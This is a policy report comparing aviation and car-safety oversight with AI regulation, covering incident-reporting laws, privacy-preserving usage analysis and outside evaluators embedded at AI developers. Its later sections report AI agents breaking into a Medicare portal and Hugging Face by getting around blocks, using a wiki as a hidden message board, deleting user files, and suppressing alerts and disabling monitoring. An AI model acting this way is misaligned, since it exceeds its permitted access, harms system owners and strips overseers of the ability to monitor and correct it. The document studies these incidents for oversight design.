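The FAA waited again after the second crash, although some of its engineers recommended grounding the MAX because the two accidents looked similar. Airliner Watch (2023) reports that one engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard. He did not finish it, and managers did not review it, because the agency lacked detailed flight data. According to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*, a Reuters report, FAA officials were frustrated that foreign regulators were grounding the aircraft before they had data linking the two crashes.

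CNN (2023) reported that the inspector general concluded this delay by the FAA "aligned with its typical processes" but called the processes outdated. The FAA had mostly followed its normal practice of waiting for evidence that an aircraft was unsafe. Boeing had to show that the MAX was safe before certification, but once airlines were flying it, those who wanted to ground it had to show that it was unsafe.

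The FAA has since revised its procedures, partly to carry out a 2020 act of Congress. But a later case suggests that interim measures are still a weak point. In 2023, smoke entered the cabin or cockpit of two MAX aircraft after they hit birds. The inspector general found that the FAA had followed its policy but that pilots remained "vulnerable" to the same problem, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

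### Inspectors in the factory

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the plug during a repair at the factory and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place.

The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. On 12 January it kept them grounded while it asked Boeing for more data on how airlines should inspect them, and on 24 January it approved an inspection process. In 2024 the FAA stopped the aircraft before it gathered evidence, whereas in 2018 it had let the MAX keep flying in the meantime. The agency had probably learned from the earlier crashes, but the 2024 decision was also easier because fewer aircraft were involved and an inspection could show whether each one was safe.

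MCAS was part of the approved design, so every MAX had it. The missing bolts were a mistake in one factory, which a better design review would not have prevented. Airline reports might not have revealed the mistake until a panel came loose. To find such faults earlier, an inspector has to look at how the company builds its aircraft.

The FAA audited Boeing's production line and suppliers, monitored MAX 9 flights more closely and reconsidered how much authority to delegate to Boeing. It also put more inspectors in the factories of Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages. In June 2024 Mike Whitaker, then FAA Administrator, told Congress that the agency had been too hands-off before the accident and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. The DOT Office of Inspector General published a report that year titled *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing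 Production Issues Are Not Effective*.

The FAA already had an office dedicated to overseeing Boeing when the panel blew off, so regular contact with the company had not been enough to prevent the accident. Whitaker's account supports putting supervisors where the work happens rather than relying on periodic audits. It does not show that the extra inspectors prevented later faults, because Boeing was changing its management and procedures at the same time.

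The FAA also limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 and supported an increase to 47 in May 2026, after its inspectors reviewed the production lines, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. Boeing hopes to reach 63 eventually.

This limit put pressure on Boeing without grounding aircraft that were safe to fly. It also gave the FAA repeated leverage, because Boeing needed its agreement for each increase. Tarullo noticed a similar effect in banks that want permission for a merger. A supervisor of AI developers could likewise let a company keep serving its current model but, until the company fixed a weakness, limit how many customers it could add or how much computing power it could use for its next model.

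The FAA also restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, which it had withdrawn for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787, a larger jet, in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could issue all of them again. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "comparable production quality findings" in its own weeks and in Boeing's over eight months. The FAA said it would continue its inspections and audits.

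Having the regulator and Boeing certify aircraft in alternate weeks allowed a fairer comparison than regulators usually get, because the same factories built the aircraft throughout. But Boeing knew it was being tested, so the result is weak evidence of how carefully it will certify aircraft in five years. An AI supervisor could make a similar comparison before letting a developer approve its own models for internal use. The supervisor and the developer would separately assess the same series of models, and the supervisor would hand over the task only if their conclusions usually matched.

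### Which parts carry over to AI

The FAA oversees aircraft in service in addition to certifying them. Aviation is therefore not a precedent for replacing approval with continuous supervision, or for relying on approval alone. The MAX passed a five-year review despite its flaws. Amodei's June proposal, which he modelled on the FAA, is closer to how aviation works because it combines tests before release with a power to reverse a release.

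Embedded supervision might have helped with the MAX in particular. Boeing's files contained both the simulator result and the broken warning light well before the first crash, but the FAA's reporting system did not bring either to the agency's attention in time. A public supervisor with the right to read those files could have found both problems, though only by picking out a few documents from those of a huge engineering project.

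How much of aviation's approach would work for AI depends heavily on whether the developer serves the model online from computers it controls or publishes the weights.

| | Aircraft | Model served online | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Required by law | Possible, but US law does not require it | Possible, but US law does not require it |
| Who can see failures in use | The manufacturer, airlines and the FAA | Mainly the developer and its customers | Mainly whoever runs the copy |
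| Who can apply a fix | The owner of each aircraft | The developer, for all users at once | Each person who runs a copy |
| Can a regulator stop every copy? | Yes, in its own jurisdiction | Largely, through the developer | No |

A model served online is easier to take out of service than an aircraft, as the sudden withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 showed. The FAA has to reach every airline with an affected aircraft, while an AI regulator would need to reach only one developer and the few cloud companies that host its model. The developer can also install a fix for all its customers at once, whereas US airlines waited more than 21 months to fly passengers on the MAX again.

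The FAA has to judge whether a fault in one aircraft is likely to exist in others. Copies of an AI model are identical, so they all share any weakness, though its effects depend on what each customer has connected the model to. An AI regulator would find it harder to define an "unsafe condition", because a frontier model, unlike the Boeing 737 MAX, has no approved design and no agreed limits on how often it may fail.

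An order to withdraw a model would also have to cover internal deployment, or the developer could keep using the model to write training code.

The FAA's risk formula transfers less well to AI because it works best when parts fail at random and at a fairly steady rate. Once one person discovers a jailbreak, others can copy it on purpose, so the number of failures can jump overnight. A new model can also reach millions of people within days, whereas only 387 MAX aircraft were in service almost two years after the first delivery. A regulator that let a faulty model keep running while the developer prepared a fix might therefore accept a much larger risk in a week than the FAA did in several months.

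A regulator mostly loses the power to stop a model once its weights are public. Aircraft are on a public register, are hard to hide and need runways, whereas nobody keeps a register of downloaded models. A regulator could order cloud companies to stop hosting a dangerous model and websites to stop offering it for download, which would keep it away from many casual users. But the regulator could not find every private copy, and people who wanted to misuse the model would be the least likely to install a fix.

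Approval before release is therefore most needed for models with public weights. For a model served online, continuous supervision can make up for some of what an earlier review missed, if the supervisor learns about problems quickly and has the legal power to act.

Even with those advantages, aviation regulators often learned about faults only after people had died. The FAA had a reporting system, a risk formula and the power to ground every MAX in the United States, but it grounded them only after a second crash had brought the death toll to 346.

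## What regulators can learn from AI systems in use

An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep every request, every answer and every command that an AI agent issues, which is far more than an aircraft maker learns from airlines. It can search these records months later for faults that nobody noticed at the time. A supervisor with access to the records could look for faults without waiting for an accident. As of December 2026, though, regulators mostly get reports that developers write about events they consider serious enough to report.

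### What a developer records

Usage logs show what people ask a model to do, how often it refuses, and which tools an agent uses. A supervisor could use them to see that a model sold for writing code had become popular for medical advice, which the launch tests may not have covered. Detailed logs can also show how an incident unfolded. After the July break-in, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

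Misuse reports start with a user's complaint, a tip from another company or an account that looks suspicious to the developer's staff. They show who is abusing a model and how. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic described a hacking campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations. These reports cover only the people the developer caught, so an increase in reports may mean more abuse or better detection.

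OpenAI's customer guide *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an alert from software that watches AI agents shows only that someone should review what the agent did. Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose agents complete 10 million tasks and misbehave in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and wrongly flags one good case in 1,000 will raise about 10,090 alerts, of which 90 are real. A supervisor would learn very little from the number of alerts without also knowing how many of them staff had reviewed and what they found.

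A developer's internal incident records contain its staff's conclusions about what went wrong. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, describes how it handles incidents. The company may learn of a possible incident through automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff judge how severe it is, look for the root cause, and then work out whether any law requires a report. The incidents that staff decided not to report would probably be the most valuable to a supervisor.

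### Summaries instead of conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and most would not want an official to read the logs. Developers have found ways to study usage while reading very few conversations. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A model records features of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and software groups similar conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each group, leaving out private details, and sorts the groups into broader categories. The system drops groups that are too small and checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person. An analyst might then see how many conversations were about writing job adverts, without seeing any of the adverts.

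Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio reproduced the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Real conversations are messier, so its accuracy on them may be lower. Grouping conversations can also reveal abuse that no single conversation would. For example, Clio found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although each request looked harmless.

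The main loss is rare events, which matter most to a supervisor of catastrophic risk. If the system drops every group with fewer than 1,000 conversations, 40 people seeking help with a pathogen won't appear in the results. A summary also can't show whether a dangerous answer was correct, or what the user did with it. The model that writes the descriptions may also describe a conversation as innocent when the user has disguised its purpose.

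A supervisor could recover some of the detail that a developer's summary leaves out by choosing the questions. It might ask the developer to search all its logs for requests about a particular pathogen and return only the count, however small. It could then check a small random sample of the matching conversations, with the names removed. Without the sample, the supervisor would have to trust the developer's search as well as its summary.

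### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

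The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company that lacks some facts must still report what it knows. Its reports should eventually cover related patterns, including data on near misses.

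A separate duty covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers must report incidents within 15 days, or two in urgent cases, to authorities in the country where the incident happened, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes early warning as the purpose of these reports. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including this duty, to December 2027.

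California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

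New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition closely follows California's, but developers will have 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Access to underlying data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Commission can demand information and evaluate the model |
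| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days, or less in urgent cases | National authorities | Authorities can demand documents and, under strict conditions, source code |
| California SB 53 | Injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | The Office of Emergency Services | No standing access to logs |
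| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No standing access to logs |

### The Commission's first requests

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Its power to evaluate models comes closer to embedded supervision than anything else in these laws. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the Commission can examine the model through an API or even through its source code, and can appoint outside experts to do so.

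The AI Office sent its first requests within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler is a lawyer who represents AI providers, so he is probably right about the date. The title matters because, for some AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it answers misleadingly. But the act's separate article on general-purpose models requires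 their providers to supply what the Commission asks for, so on that reading the requests were binding whatever their title.

It is less clear whether the act covers the recent break-ins. The act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt that it applies, while a Commission official believes it can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission's powers, like a launch review, come too late for such incidents.

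The Commission also lacks practice at testing models. In July it was still negotiating how to test Anthropic's Mythos model without letting the company learn sensitive information, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. By September it was building its own secure test environments, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

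### Five years of crash reports

American car regulators have run a similar reporting system for longer. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and cars with advanced driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot.

The order's reporting rule is easy to apply. A company must report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious, for instance because it killed someone or set off an airbag. The company does not have to decide whether its software was to blame, and it must report even if the software switched itself off a second before impact. Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash after learning of it, and an amendment in force from June 2025 gave them five.

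Problems with the data appeared as soon as NHTSA published it. The first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, and 273 of them were Teslas. These counts could not show whether Teslas were more dangerous than other cars, because Tesla could detect many crashes remotely, while other makers often learned of one only when a customer complained. NHTSA also did not collect the miles each company's cars had driven with the system on, so nobody could calculate a crash rate from the reports. Some crashes appeared more than once because several companies had reported them. Companies could also keep details such as the description of the crash out of the public files as confidential business information.

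Even Tesla missed most minor crashes. NHTSA found that Tesla's cars mainly sent data when an airbag or similar device went off, which happens in only about 18% of crashes that police record.

A few similar reports can justify an investigation even when the overall count means little. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four reports of crashes in fog, sun glare or other poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. NHTSA also investigated Waymo's self-driving cars after a series of incidents that included collisions with gates and chains, and in May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles.

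Reporting also let NHTSA punish concealment. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging, and the company later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise could hardly have kept the crash itself secret, because it happened on a city street, but an AI agent could break into a computer without any witnesses.

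### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the website's owner did not notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run its own commands on the server, and it read internal files and created a small test file. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said, "The AI agent found a way around those blocks" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The portal held no individual medical records.

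OpenAI's security staff had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. They found it in a review of past agent activity that the company had begun partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after the email was sent, so the government caused some of the delay.

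The table shows the latest date for a first report if each rule had applied and OpenAI had learned of the break-in on 12 August.

| Rule | Latest date | Would it have required a report? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Possibly |
| EU code, other serious harm | 27 August | Probably not |
| California SB 53 | 27 August | Probably not |
| New York RAISE Act, if already in force | 15 August | Probably not |

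The European rule comes closest to applying. The code counts cyberattacks as cybersecurity breaches, but this one would have to be "serious". OpenAI could also argue that the act does not cover an internal agent that did its damage outside Europe. In California and New York the obstacle is more basic, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI.

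Every deadline would have started when OpenAI discovered the break-in, so none would have shortened the first 54 days. None of the rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, although only the agency could repair the portal. A trigger like the one for car crashes would have worked better. It would have required OpenAI to file a report and tell the system's owner whenever an agent entered someone else's system without permission, without having to judge how serious the break-in was.

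A supervisor with standing access to OpenAI's incident records could have learned of the break-in in mid-August, but no earlier, because no record of it existed before then. The supervisor could still have asked in June how OpenAI would know if an agent had broken into something, and an honest answer might have led to an earlier search.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. No court has ruled on the allegation. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not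 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been harmless.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI developer has found. The company also said it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The state is relying on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. It wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. California got the figure of 80, if it is right, from an investigation that followed a scandal and included a subpoena in October. The public learned of it through a lawsuit. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report most such cases unless someone was injured or a catastrophe became more likely.

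The complaint also says that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A supervisor who sees no alerts would therefore need separate evidence that the monitor was running, such as a log that the agents can't edit.

### Where the records run out

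Developers have already left gaps in what they report. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in but filed no formal report when its agents used a German software wiki as a message board, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports. The wiki had previously had about 20 edits in a decade. OpenAI may not have broken any rule, because the case doesn't fit cleanly into either of the code's categories, security breaches and serious harm, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. But a reporting system should catch early signs such as 17,000 unauthorised posts.

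Information from other people can fill some of these gaps. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects reports of incidents from press articles. One entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), covers a fault that users could see for themselves. Press reports are much less likely to reveal faults that occur inside a company or that a customer would rather keep quiet.

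Customers' contracts can also greatly limit what regulators learn. A hospital or law firm may insist that the developer keep no record of its conversations. OpenAI's standard terms for API customers have called for deleting logs after 30 days. If a customer's agent had broken into the Medicare portal under those terms, OpenAI's evidence could have been deleted well before the August search. A law could require developers to keep a minimal record for longer, such as which outside systems an agent contacted, without keeping the conversation.

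Some models also run on computers that the developer doesn't control. When a business uses a model through a cloud company, the logs may stay with the cloud company, so a supervisor would need access there too. If a model's weights are public, there may be no central log.

Finally, a count of incidents means little without a measure of use. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic found three break-ins when it searched more than 140,000 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. If OpenAI's alleged 80 cases all came from its search of "billions" of runs, its rate would be lower than one in 20 million, hundreds of times lower than Anthropic's. This difference would be weak evidence that OpenAI's agents are safer, because the companies may have counted different things, and many of OpenAI's runs may have had no way to reach the internet. A fairer comparison would divide break-ins by the hours agents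 spent with internet access. Developers would also have to report how many of those hours they had searched, because a company that searched more thoroughly could find more break-ins and so appear more dangerous.

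## What embedded evaluators could see and publish in 2026

When a developer searches its own records, it decides where to look. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI also let three outsiders look, two from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Reuters reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data, and received a more complete set of transcripts of the agents' activity only on the last visit. Under the original plan, they would have had to write their report without those transcripts.

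Three people working on site for six days have at most 18 person-days. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. The team acknowledged that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt said the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong.

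OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood Research also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access they eventually got. But they admitted that they did not want to deter developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A bank examiner has less reason to worry about this, because a bank can't decline its next examination.

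### From pledges to terms

On 12 September, about two weeks after that report, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators employee-level access. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access that day, and OpenAI said soon afterwards that assessors should have "editorial independence".

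Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter the same month. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They wanted evaluators to control their findings, have broad access to the companies and be safe from retaliation.

The one-page White House Accord followed on 29 September. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the accord sets no rules on how evaluators should work. A company could therefore comply through a much narrower arrangement than Amodei and Altman had promised.

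The companies and the evaluators worked out the details in private. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October, more than three weeks after the pledges, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

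Even under the terms described in these replies, the companies could still have a good deal of control. A right to approve a newcomer's report is editorial control over that report, even if Anthropic intends it to be temporary. How much control OpenAI gets from redactions depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw one contract that let a company stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology firms' contractors normally work under such terms, but they don't usually have to tell the public whether their client is dangerous.

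Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator, Faculty, shows how hard it is to avoid commercial ties. Faculty is an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic chose it in September to test models and assess whether they behave as intended, before the two had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but the two have had a partnership since 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's business customers, so a damaging report from Faculty could hurt Accenture's sales.

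### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article.

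METR is at the top of a system with three tiers, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- The second tier gets more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but evaluators can challenge them in public.
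- The third tier has employee-level access and similar publication rights to the second. So far METR is the only member.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction is unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

News reports differ on what METR may see. According to NDTV, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of architecture as things Anthropic may redact, which implies that METR might see them but not publish them. The difference could matter a lot if Anthropic designed a model that did most of its reasoning without writing it down. An evaluator who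 knew this could warn that the model's chain of thought no longer revealed much, even if the details stayed secret, whereas one who could not look at the architecture might keep relying on the chain of thought.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Starting with a small project is reasonable, but the company under review decides whether the reviewer moves up a tier. This gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable while Anthropic can also block publication.

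### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it over its agents' break-ins. Each has a separate subject:

- Apollo Research will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether anyone reading their reasoning would notice.
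- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

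OpenAI presents this as a first phase. The company and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not agreed on its scope. METR has already tested the monitoring of AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic and found new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since patched. OpenAI and Transluce plan an eight-week follow-up in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

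The agreements still fall short of what Altman promised. thezvi points out that they are short pilots that give assessors no access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, and limit whom they can talk to. According to Mother Jones, in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI admits in a footnote that the scope it agreed to is "less expansive". None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was one of the main reasons for putting outsiders inside the company.

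OpenAI says its rules balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and that nobody has yet standardised such assessments. ITPro reports that OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. That may well be true, since the accord requires little. As thezvi notes, OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

Two of the restrictions limit what the public will learn. One bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the danger from such models is a large part of the case for embedding evaluators.

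The other restriction is that Apollo Research may publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. To publish an engineer's claim that managers ignored a warning about a training run, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as messages sent at the time, which may be on Slack. The rule is partly sensible, because an engineer may be wrong or have a grudge, but it would be much easier to accept if assessors could search for the evidence themselves.

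### The three dismissals

Assessors also need employees who are willing to talk to them. That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi does not judge whether the dismissals were justified but expects them to make others more cautious about working with outsiders.

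The three argue that the new agreements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access and scope. He says he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

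The researchers have an obvious grievance, and a company has to be able to dismiss people who give away secrets. But the effect on remaining staff doesn't depend much on who was right. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell assessors will probably say less. A written rule that listed what they may share, and protected those who kept to it, would help OpenAI as well as the assessors.

### The terms compared

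METR's right to publish grew during 2026. In June, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic could edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5. In another study, from August to October, METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public. The October agreement narrows what Anthropic may redact.

The table compares four arrangements in which outsiders worked with a company's internal records.

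| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic, October agreement | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 3 people | About 2.5 full-time posts | 6 people | 6 people |
| Time | 6 days on site | 11 weeks | Since October 2026 | 4 months |
| What they can see | Transcripts of the agents' activity | Test scores of unreleased models, data on training and staffing, a private risk report | Systems open to Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
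| What they can't see | The fuller transcripts, until the last visit | Anything Anthropic declined to share | Customer data, privileged material and architecture, by some accounts | Slack, and anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| Talking to staff | – | About 15 interviews | Anthropic encourages it | OpenAI chooses the staff |
| Right to publish | Yes, after comments from OpenAI | Yes | Yes, without approval | Yes, two reports |
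| Redactions | Non-public information | Any non-public information | Narrow categories, open to public challenge | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Payment from the company | None to METR | None, apart from free use of models | None | – |
| Power to stop anything | None | None | None | None |

### What METR reported from inside Anthropic

METR's fullest report of the year, published on 5 November, came from the 11-week study of research speed, which began well before Amodei's pledge and had separate terms. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the evidence METR used, including internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and staff's use of AI. METR worked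 entirely from records and interviews. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

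Interviews added explanations missing from the data. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, staff said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, with good reason, since someone who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

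Outsiders can check little of this. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain where they affected a finding. It included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

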